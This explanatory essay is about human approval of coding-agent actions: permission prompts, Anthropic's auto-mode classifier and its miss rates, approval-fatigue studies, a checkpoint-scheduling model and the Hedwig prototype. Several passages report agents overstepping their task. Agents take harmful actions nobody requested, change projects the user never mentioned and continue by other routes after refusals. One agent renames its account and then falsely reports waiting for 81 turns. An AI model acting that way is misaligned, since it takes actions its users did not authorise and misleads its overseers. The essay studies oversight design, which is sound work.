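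Allow rules let a programmer approve her test command once and still see prompts for everything else, but many people write rules that allow nearly anything. According to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python. (It's unclear whether these are shares of all users or of those who had written rules.) Allowing an interpreter is hardly narrower than allowing every command, because a Python program can delete or upload files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

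Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let the company's Codex agent run any command beginning with "python". They argue that frequent prompts can make people less safe by driving them to switch the protection off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports this with a study of 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed actions without prompting. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever the script contains.

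### How Codex and Copilot ask

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a boundary enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent can read files, edit them and run commands inside the project folder without asking, with network access turned off. It asks before leaving the folder or using the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends this setting for folders under version control and a read-only setting for others, where a bad edit would be harder to undo. Users can also send these requests to an automatic reviewer, called Auto-review, or turn off both the sandbox and the prompts.

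GitHub Copilot in VS Code is closer to Claude Code's original default. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three levels. Under the default, Manual, common read-only commands run automatically and the user must confirm riskier ones, such as deletions. Under Assisted, a language model assesses each action and the user must confirm any it doesn't approve. Under Allow all, nothing needs confirmation. In Copilot's prompts, the user can approve a command once, for the session or permanently. She can also extend the approval to all commands that begin the same way, for example with "npm run build", so a narrow rule is about as easy to create as a broad one.

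Copilot prompts the user when its reviewer flags an action. Codex and Claude Code instead send a refusal to the agent, which usually looks for another way to do the job. These two products therefore interrupt the user less, but she also sees less of what the agent tried to do.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Read-only actions run immediately, as do actions covered by the user's allow rules, though auto mode ignores rules as broad as "any Python command". Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

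The classifier is a separate language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the action before deciding whether to block it.

The two stages illustrate the choice of threshold in Horvitz's formula. In tests of the March version, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent but raised the share of dangerous actions missed to 17 percent, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

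The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it could mistake a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) for permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

A user can lift some blocks by giving permission in the chat. To allow a force-push, for example, she has to name the branch, not just say "You can force-push", and her permission normally covers only one action. Giving such specific permission takes more effort than clicking "Yes", but it is much better evidence that she knows what she is approving.

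If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the manual prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next prompted action. The classifier's occasional mistakes should rarely trigger a pause. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions, and three in a row would almost never happen by chance. Repeated blocks more likely mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems or that Claude keeps trying to do something it shouldn't, and a person can help in either case.

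Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, but users who had chosen another default kept it. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A classifier will therefore approve actions for many people who don't program.

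Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic justified the change partly by noting that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which it takes as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but the approval rate alone doesn't show it.

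The approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully a user reviews requests, because it depends mostly on how many of them are safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of which should be refused. A user who reads every request and makes no mistakes approves 99 percent, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100 percent. A user who refuses 30 requests at random approves 97 percent, and will probably approve all ten bad ones.

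OpenAI's automatic reviewer is a useful comparison because it doesn't get tired, yet it still approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox lets 9,280 run without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven, and Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of those rejections. In manual mode, a person would have to answer all 720 requests to stop the same seven.

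Users' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them and 20.6 percent approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee, P03, noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Wu and colleagues found that users with these habits can still review code carefully.

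About three quarters of respondents told Salerno and colleagues that they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, a user could click through harmless prompts and still stop the dangerous one, but testing this requires showing people a dangerous request.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but no dangerous command ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier.

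The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full set of results follows:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent. Adding a person's approval to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of commands stopped by less than one percentage point, while bringing back every prompt.

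Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue in coding agents. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands. Fewer prompts might bring a tired user back to that rate, but she would still approve about five out of six dangerous commands. Perhaps many testers couldn't tell what the commands would do, or didn't think it was their job to object.

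The participants had little reason to object, because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk. A developer would probably be more alert if an agent asked to delete her company's customer database. The result therefore doesn't show that developers miss 86 percent of dangerous commands in their own codebases.

Other features of the experiment could make real approvals look safer than they are. People who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, while a developer who has used Claude Code for months has seen thousands of prompts and may be hurrying to meet a deadline. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas Anthropic says an overeager agent's real mistakes tend to look like reasonable problem-solving. These are harder for people to spot, and apparently for the classifier too, since it missed 17 percent of the real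 cases and 11 percent of the planted ones.

The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100 percent. The earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent suggests that the classifier is far from refusing everything, but that rate comes from Anthropic employees' sessions and an older version.

Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was about to make auto mode the default. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss for that reason, but an independent replication with developers working on their own projects would be much more informative.

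Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But the sample included only flagged sessions, and users had chosen their own modes. Some may well have chosen manual approval because they were about to work on a production system, which would make manual sessions look more dangerous.

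### People can do better

An independent experiment shows that people don't always approve so freely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions or announcing her trip in public. Participants who had to approve every action refused these seven 59.6 percent of the time.

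The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money, so participants didn't have to interpret a shell command. More than a third of the requests also deserved refusal, which gave participants a reason to keep checking. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, possibly after dozens of harmless ones. The experiments differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most, but the makers of coding agents could easily try clearer prompts.

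Participants were no more careful when they saw fewer prompts. In a second version, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and left participants with ten prompts, including all seven for actions that went too far. They refused those seven actions 53.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than when they saw all 18 prompts, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They stopped only about 40 percent of the unwanted actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Yan's result suggests that designers can't rely on settings to solve the problem, because people often use them to postpone the decision.

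*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. In its example, a safeguard that sends the reviewer 500 actions a day leads to worse outcomes than one that sends five. This result comes from a model of a tiring reviewer rather than a study of people, but it explains how asking about more actions could make an agent less safe, if the extra prompts leave the reviewer with too little attention to catch a dangerous action.

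### Plans get more objections

Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. Anthropic interprets this difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

That is plausible, but approval and rejection rates aren't proof of how much attention users pay. Many of the rejections may be requests for a revision, because one option below a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user tell Claude what to change. People often choose plan mode because they want to discuss the work.

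A plan also contains many decisions. Suppose it contains 16, and the user objects to each with the same 3 percent probability as to a permission request. The probability that she objects to at least one is:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 0.39

So the whole difference could arise without anyone reading plans more carefully. The figure of 16 is illustrative, and real objections aren't independent. The plan would still be a better place to ask, because the user could raise her objections in one interruption instead of 16, before Claude had built anything.

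By rejecting a plan, she can also make clear that she objects to the whole approach. A permission prompt shows only one step, and refusing that step may not change the approach. P12, one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, refused several requests from Codex, which then carried on in another way. P12 couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the refusals.

This suggests that designers should ask the user what the agent should do and have a classifier check each action for harm. Claude Code supports this by letting the user approve a plan and start auto mode with the same choice.

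### Harmless but unwanted

The user still has to check that Claude's edits are what she wanted, because the classifier doesn't review edits inside the project folder. When it does review an action, it takes her wishes into account mainly to decide whether she has authorised something risky. Suppose she asks Claude to correct how the payment form displays prices, and Claude rewrites the form with a different library. She didn't want the rewrite, even if it works and is safe, and she would have to find it herself when she reviews the code. The same is true of an edit that departs from a plan she has approved.

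Salerno and colleagues report an example of the problem. Participant P06 gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it also changed others. The agent had permission to edit those files, but P06 hadn't asked it to.

Auto mode may make such misunderstandings more common. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Yet Wu and colleagues' respondents listed ambiguous instructions among the situations in which they most wanted a check-in. A programmer who turns on auto mode to avoid approving shell commands may not realise that she will also get fewer questions about what she meant.

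### When to review actions personally

Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and some of its customers already do. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches out of auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each command himself. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. At Garner Health, Evan Magnussen has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

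Following the advice means reviewing actions manually, which the testers did badly. To beat the classifier, a reviewer has to catch more than about 83 to 89 percent of dangerous actions, depending on which of Anthropic's figures one uses. An engineer who switches to manual review for half an hour to change a live database might manage that, because she knows the system, expects danger and hasn't spent the morning approving file edits. Someone who leaves manual review on all day probably won't catch that many.

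Switching modes also means losing the classifier's review of every other action in the session. With an ask rule, a developer can instead require a prompt before any command that deploys to production, while the classifier continues to review her other commands. She then sees few prompts, all for actions she has already decided to check.

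## Scheduling checks in a long task to save the user's time

Claude Code's classifier and Horvitz's thresholds both apply to one action at a time. In a long task, an early mistake can spoil all the work that follows, so it matters how far an agent gets before the user checks. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. Its model chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected time to complete the whole task correctly.

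### How eight people found an agent's mistakes

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks: planning a trip, filling an online shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing Overcooked, a cooking game. Participants checked every step of their first task. In the other four, they let the agent finish before checking anything.

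Users usually dealt with mistakes in a pattern that Zhou and colleagues call Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo. They first checked whether the final screen showed what they wanted. If it didn't, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. For example, an agent's log listed a click on July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the screenshot showed July 9. After finding the wrong step, they told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the work from there.

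Participants reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of the 40 trials and corrected the agent in 33. Two people who knew Overcooked well skipped straight to the key moments. In two of the invoice trials, participants downloaded the spreadsheet and fixed it themselves. Participants missed an error in five trials, though in some of these it was debatable whether the agent had made one, such as when it chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

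Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. P6 did not want to check every step either, and would "rather do it myself". One of the agents let users take control at any time, but six said they were still unsure when to look.

The pattern partly results from the instructions. People who are allowed to check only at the end have to search a finished run for the mistake.

### The formula for expected time

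In the model, each step has a probability of success. Once a step goes wrong, every later step counts as wrong until the user intervenes. After each step, the system either lets the agent continue or asks the user to check, and the user always checks at the end.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. She first spends time confirming the result. If every step since *i* was right, the only time left to count is the expected time from *j* to the end of the task. If something went wrong, she inspects the steps after *i* one by one until she finds the first wrong one, step *m*. She corrects it, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. The task then continues from step *m* − 1, the last one she has found to be right. The model averages over the possible positions of the first error.

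If every step has the same costs (the model also allows them to differ), the expected time is:

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time to redo one step. V(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) over all choices of j, which is the expected remaining time with the best schedule. V is zero after the final check.

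The formula leaves out the time the agent's first run through the steps takes, which is the same on any schedule. Correction time doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, because the user has to fix the same errors no matter when she finds them.

The formula also gives a corrected step the same chance of failing as before, unless the system updates its estimate. This seems pessimistic for a mistake the user can explain in a sentence, but reasonable for a kind of step the agent is bad at.

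### Two steps by hand

An example task has two steps, each with a 0.9 chance of success. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time, and the example leaves out correction time.

It is easiest to begin with the last step. If the user has already verified step 1, she spends one unit confirming step 2. There is a 0.1 chance that it is wrong, in which case she spends one unit on diagnosis, the agent spends one on redoing it, and they are back where they started:

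V(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + V(1))

Solving this gives V(1) = 1.2 / 0.9 = 1.33.

If she checks only at the end, step 1 is the first error with probability 0.1. She then inspects one step, and the agent redoes two. Step 2 is the first error with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. She then inspects two steps, and the agent redoes one:

T(0, 2) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + T(0, 2)) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33)

This gives T(0, 2) = 1.69 / 0.9 = 1.88. If she checks after each step instead, the expected time is:

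T(0, 1) = 1 + 0.9 × 1.33 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + T(0, 1))

This gives T(0, 1) = 2.4 / 0.9 = 2.67, so a single check at the end is better. With a success probability of 0.5, checking each step is better (8.0 units, versus 8.5 for a single check at the end), because the agent more often builds step 2 on a faulty step 1. The two strategies perform equally well at a success probability of about 0.62.

That break-even point depends on the formula including a unit of diagnosis even when only one step has run since the last check. This is questionable, because the user then already knows which step is wrong. Without that unit, checking each step would be better at any success probability below about 0.78.

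### Five steps, worked backwards

For longer tasks, Zhou and colleagues use dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving its smallest parts first and reusing the answers. Their program begins with the last step, where the only option is to check at the end. It then works backward one step at a time, comparing every possible next check and keeping the best.

In their example, the five steps succeed with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and each cost is again one unit. The formula gives these results, in the order the program finds them:

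| Steps already verified | Best next check | Expected remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The user should therefore check after step 2 and again at the end, which takes an expected 7.5 units of time, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end. The early check comes just after the two least reliable steps, before the agent builds on them.

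The table also shows when the user should check next after an error. If she finds at the first check that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, she has one verified step, so her next check comes after step 3. The program has to run again only if the agent changes its plan.

### What 48 people gained

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. The researchers simulated the agent to control how long it took and where it went wrong. Each participant supervised it in shopping, image editing and Overcooked. In each domain, they did two similar tasks, one with the model's intermediate checks and one with a single check at the end. Both tasks contained an error at the same point, modelled on real failures such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. A seventh task had no error, so that participants wouldn't expect one every time.

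Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or by 13.54 percent.

| Domain | Steps | Time to run a step | Check at the end only | Intermediate checks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 20 s | 272.9 s | 225.3 s | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 10 s | 233.3 s | 215.9 s | 7.5% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 10 s | 313.5 s | 264.5 s | 15.6% |

All three reductions are statistically significant, though the one for Overcooked is only barely so (p = 0.044). The overall average seems to include fewer trials from Overcooked than from the other domains, since weighting the three domains equally would give 235 seconds for intermediate checks instead of 229.

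The benefit of intermediate checks depended heavily on when the agent made its error. The checks shortened the task by about 29 percent when the error came early and by 2 percent when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5 percent longer.

Every task in this comparison contained an error, which favours intermediate checks. An agent with a 91 percent success rate per step, the figure for image editing, would complete about a third of its 12-step tasks without a mistake, and in those tasks intermediate checks would only add time. But a real run can contain several errors, and a corrected step can fail again, which makes checking at the end slower than it was in the experiment.

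The formula can account for all of this. In their simulations of image editing, Zhou and colleagues assume 10 seconds to confirm a result, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to run one. With these figures, the best schedule for a 12-step task is to check every four steps. The average time, including the first run but not corrections, is about 198 seconds, compared with 236 for a single check at the end. This 16 percent saving is about twice what participants achieved in image editing, so the experiment doesn't obviously exaggerate the benefit.

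The study leaves open whether the exact placement of the checks matters. All the steps within a domain had the same costs and success rate, so a good schedule spaces the checks almost evenly. Zhou and colleagues also simulated policies that placed checks at random. The best of these used as many checks as the model's schedule and was only slightly slower. For tasks like these, a designer could get most of the benefit by choosing a sensible number of checks. Placement should matter more when some steps are riskier than others. In a simulation where four of 16 steps succeeded only 75 percent of the time, the model's schedule had more of its checks among those four.

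Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference. Most disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. However, the agent had made a mistake in six of their seven tasks, and people might be less keen on checks if the agent usually got everything right.

### Whose time the checks save

Intermediate checks mostly saved waiting time. On average, the agent's running time made up 78 percent of a task, confirming 13 percent and diagnosing 9 percent. Diagnosis took about 22 seconds, and intermediate checks shortened it by 17 percent, or about four seconds. Participants spent more time confirming overall because there were more checks, although each was quicker. They may therefore have had to be attentive for longer, while waiting less for the agent to redo its work.

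It's also unclear how long they really waited. Six tasks averaging 247 seconds would take almost 25 minutes, but the sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

Less waiting clearly benefits developers who sit and watch the agent, but many do other things while it works. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and asked them to draw how they supervise them. The developers distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it, when they might plan another task or watch YouTube. Another minute of the agent's time matters little to a developer who is busy with something else, but coming back to check interrupts that other activity. In the model, checks become less frequent when redoing work is less of a burden and when confirming is more of one.

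### Would the schedule suit a coding agent?

Neither study included programming tasks. The developers in Park and colleagues' study did follow a similar cycle of reviewing the agent's work, telling it what to change or fixing the code by hand, and then reviewing the result. But several of the model's assumptions fit code less well.

The model assumes that the user isn't very familiar with the task and so reviews the agent's steps from the beginning. But a developer can run the tests, read the diff and repair a faulty function without knowing which step produced it. Diagnosis then takes less time than the model assumes, which is a reason to check less often.

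In the model, once the user has verified a step, that step and everything before it count as correct. This is optimistic, given that participants in the first study missed errors in five of 40 trials and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Code that was correct when verified may also break later. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, some of whom felt they had to review all the code again after each fix because the agent might have changed other parts. One developer, P02, found that correcting an agent partway through a run didn't work, and had to rewrite the prompt and start again. A checkpoint would still have revealed the problem sooner, but P02 would have had to redo the earlier steps anyway.

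The model also needs a clear difference between right and wrong. A failing test often provides one, but a request for a simpler payment form doesn't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising agents that operate a computer, found that what counted as an error could be subjective and that users often changed their criteria as they went. A user could therefore approve a step at the first checkpoint and consider it wrong at the second, even though the agent had done exactly what she asked.

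A check may miss even a clear error if it comes before the error has visible effects. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents, with a median length of 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of failure typically came around step 16. These runs support Zhou and colleagues' case for early checks, since so much work followed the mistake. But a developer who checked after step 10 might have seen nothing wrong and told the agent to continue.

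Software that searches a failed run for the mistake has the same difficulty. The diagnosis tool in *TrajAudit* (2026) found the decisive error in only 19 to 26 percent of cases when the error was in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54 to 57 percent when it was near the middle. The tool usually picked a later step, where the consequences of a bad plan first appeared. Early errors therefore do the most harm if left uncorrected and are among the hardest to recognise. This is another reason to have the user check the plan before the agent starts.

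### Harm, ownership and learning

The model includes only time in the cost of a step. If renaming a variable and emptying a database table take equally long to run and redo, and are equally likely to go wrong, the model treats them alike. Zhou and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk to the cost of redoing a step, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. The model's checks come after a step, but a check on an irreversible action would have to come before it. Many of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed wanted a check-in before critical changes.

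Redoing a step also doesn't necessarily undo the effects of the first attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the account's name back.

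Wang and colleagues had Claude analyse 95 failed runs, few of which involved coding. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have fixed only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The correction stage in Zhou and colleagues' pattern is essential for such failures, because the user has to change the plan or policy as well as restore the earlier state.

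A check can also be worthwhile even when it saves no time. PISTA's users felt that a spreadsheet was more their own when they took part in each step. Park and colleagues analysed developers' online discussions and found that some developers read an agent's code to keep understanding the system they were building. A student may need to see each step to learn from it. The model would remove all of these checks if the agent were reliable enough.

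### Automated tests and better agents

A coding agent can run tests without taking up the user's attention. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculated how often an agent should run an automated check if a failed one sends it back to the previous checkpoint. When errors are rare and checks are fairly cheap, the best number of steps between checks is roughly:

interval ≈ √(cost of a check / error rate per step)

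The time a check takes is measured in steps. If a check takes four times as long, the interval between checks should be about twice as long.

They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, in which it got 4.9 percent of the steps wrong. For a check that takes as much work as one step, the formula gives an interval of √(1 / 0.049) = 4.5 steps, and checking every four steps took the least work of the intervals they tested. When a check took as much work as 16 steps, it was best to check only once, at the end. A developer's attention is far more valuable than the computing time for most test runs, so by this reasoning an agent should test its work much more often than it asks her to look at it.

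Tests also raise the success rate in Zhou and colleagues' model. Suppose a coding agent gets 10 percent of its steps wrong, and its tests catch 80 percent of those errors in time for the agent to fix them. Only 2 percent of the steps then contain an error that reaches the user. The chance that a 16-step task contains no such error rises from 19 to 72 percent, so the user needs fewer checkpoints.

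Errors that the tests miss, such as a misunderstood request, probably take longer to find. The agent may also have written the tests based on the same misunderstanding. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. A scheduler built on that assumption would overestimate the success rate and bring the developer back too late.

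Better agents need fewer checks, even without tests. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the model places a check after nearly every step when the success rate per step is 70 percent or lower. The number of checks falls quickly above 80 percent, and at 99 percent only the final check remains. Their experiment assumed agents that complete about 30 percent of whole tasks without an error, and many current agents do much better. But people also give better agents longer tasks. At 99 percent per step, an agent has a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

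### Fitting the schedule to the person

In the experiment, all participants got the same schedule within a domain. Zhou and colleagues based it on average times from a pilot with ten people and updated the averages after every five to ten participants. They leave personal schedules to future work, but suggest starting with the average confirmation and diagnosis times and adjusting them for each user as the system collects data.

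How quickly a person responds to checks could be a misleading guide to how many they need. Someone who clicks "confirm" without reading would appear to confirm quickly, so the model would give her more checks, which she wouldn't read either. A newcomer who reads carefully would appear slow and might get fewer checks, unless she also took a long time to diagnose errors. The system would need to measure how often people catch mistakes as well as how fast they respond.

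Zhou and colleagues also propose updating the success rates, starting with benchmark results and then counting the agent's successes and failures in the user's own work. For example, the system might start as though it had seen nine successes and one failure, an estimate of 90 percent. After two more failures, the estimate would be 9/12, or 75 percent, and the system would ask for checks more often. If the system starts with low estimates, the user checks often at first and less often as the agent proves reliable. P9 in the main study compared this to supervising a new employee.

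Such a schedule could still annoy people. Participants wanted frequent checks on important tasks, such as planning an elaborate trip, and only a final check on trivial ones, such as buying groceries. But agents often failed at shopping, so the model scheduled more checks for it than people expected. Repeated checks on a routine configuration change might likewise irritate a developer, even if her agent often gets such changes wrong.

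## Hedwig: learning from a developer's approvals when to ask

Zhou and colleagues' proposed schedule could learn how reliable an agent is, but not which changes a particular developer wants to see before the agent makes them. Hedwig, a prototype coding agent that runs in the command line, tries to learn this from the developer's approvals and refusals. Shukla, Feng and colleagues describe it in *Hedwig* (2026) and demonstrated it at a computing conference in May 2026. Two of the researchers, Kevin Feng and Amy Zhang, had earlier helped define the five roles from operator to observer.

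Before designing Hedwig, its creators surveyed 21 software engineers who use coding agents. Twenty had programmed for at least eight years, and 20 used agents at least weekly. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that get through code review, 12 about losing their understanding of the codebase, and 10 about security. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, while two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened.

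Shukla and colleagues conclude that developers want selective oversight that they can adjust, which fits these answers. They also conclude that people's preferences change as they gain or lose trust in an agent. This may be true, but a single survey can't track preferences over time. It also covered only 21 engineers, most of them very experienced, so we can learn little about beginners from their answers.

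### Rules, a score and three outcomes

Developers can give Hedwig rules in ordinary language. Hedwig classifies each rule as a hard constraint or behavioural guidance, and shows the developer its interpretation before saving it. The software around the language model enforces hard constraints, such as "Never write to files under config/prod/", whatever the model does. The model receives behavioural guidance, such as a request to reuse existing helper functions, as advice.

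When the model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) proposes an action, Hedwig checks the hard constraints first. If they don't settle the matter, a classifier gives the action a score between 0 and 1. The classifier is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, here the probability that the developer would approve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₃x₁₃

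The 13 features x describe the action, including the size of the diff, how much other code the change could affect, how risky that type of change is, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Others cover security-sensitive files, past test failures and the model's confidence. Each weight w determines how strongly a feature pushes the score up or down, and b is a baseline.

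In the demonstration, the score leads to one of three outcomes:

| Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | Goes ahead and lists the action in the session summary |
| 0.20 to 0.90 | Goes ahead and flags the action for inspection after the run |
| Below 0.20 | Stops and asks |

The lower threshold, 0.20, is surprisingly permissive. If the score is the probability of approval, Hedwig will make an edit even when there is a 70% chance that the developer would refuse it. By Horvitz's reasoning, a threshold of 0.20 between asking and acting makes sense only if an unnecessary question is four times as bad as an unwanted edit. Few developers would choose that ratio if asked directly, although the flag does make an unwanted edit easier to find, and Hedwig has other checkpoints, such as one for plans that affect several files.

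The weights start from the designers' assumptions about risk and change after every decision the developer makes. The standard update for a logistic regression is:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (decision − score) × feature

The developer's decision counts as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the developer approves an edit that scored 0.15, the difference between the decision and the score is 0.85, and the weights change a lot. If the edit scored 0.95, the difference is 0.05 and the weights hardly change. Hedwig saves the weights separately for each repository, so what it learns from a hobby project doesn't affect a payment system.

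### What the model remembers and what the developer can revoke

Hedwig keeps a separate store of short notes containing the developer's corrections, instructions and earlier design decisions. At the start of each task, it adds the relevant notes to the model's prompt, so they influence what the model proposes. The classifier influences which proposals go ahead without a question, but the model never receives the scores or weights.

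The model can also stop to ask the developer a question, for example when it is unsure of the design or before departing from the plan. The session summary counts these questions separately from the check-ins that Hedwig's rules and scores trigger. The separate counts are useful because a developer can reduce the model's questions by giving it clearer guidance, and reduce the check-ins by relaxing the rules.

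Developers can list the preferences Hedwig has inferred, the current thresholds and the changes in the weights. They can also revoke trust in one area. If a developer revokes it for the API (the part of a program that other programs call), Hedwig then asks about every API change, however many she approved before. It keeps everything else it has learned.

### One file, from first request to automatic edit

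The demonstration uses a small Python task manager that includes a file called service.py. Hedwig starts with 14 invented decisions so the classifier has some history to work with.

In the first session, the developer wants a summary of all tasks. Hedwig asks to read three files, and she approves and tells it to remember the permission. The model then asks how the new function should receive its input. She chooses the option that matches the existing code and adds that she wants fewer interruptions for low-risk internal changes. She then approves a plan to change service.py and one other file. Hedwig applies the changes, and the tests pass. The session summary lists three check-ins from Hedwig's rules and one from the model.

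In the second session, she asks for a filter by priority. Hedwig reads the files without asking, and the model doesn't repeat its design question because the earlier answer is now in its prompt. She still has to approve the plan and the edits, since she hasn't yet given lasting permission to write to these files. The summary again lists three check-ins from the rules, and none from the model. She gets one fewer check-in than in the first session because of the written notes, not the classifier.

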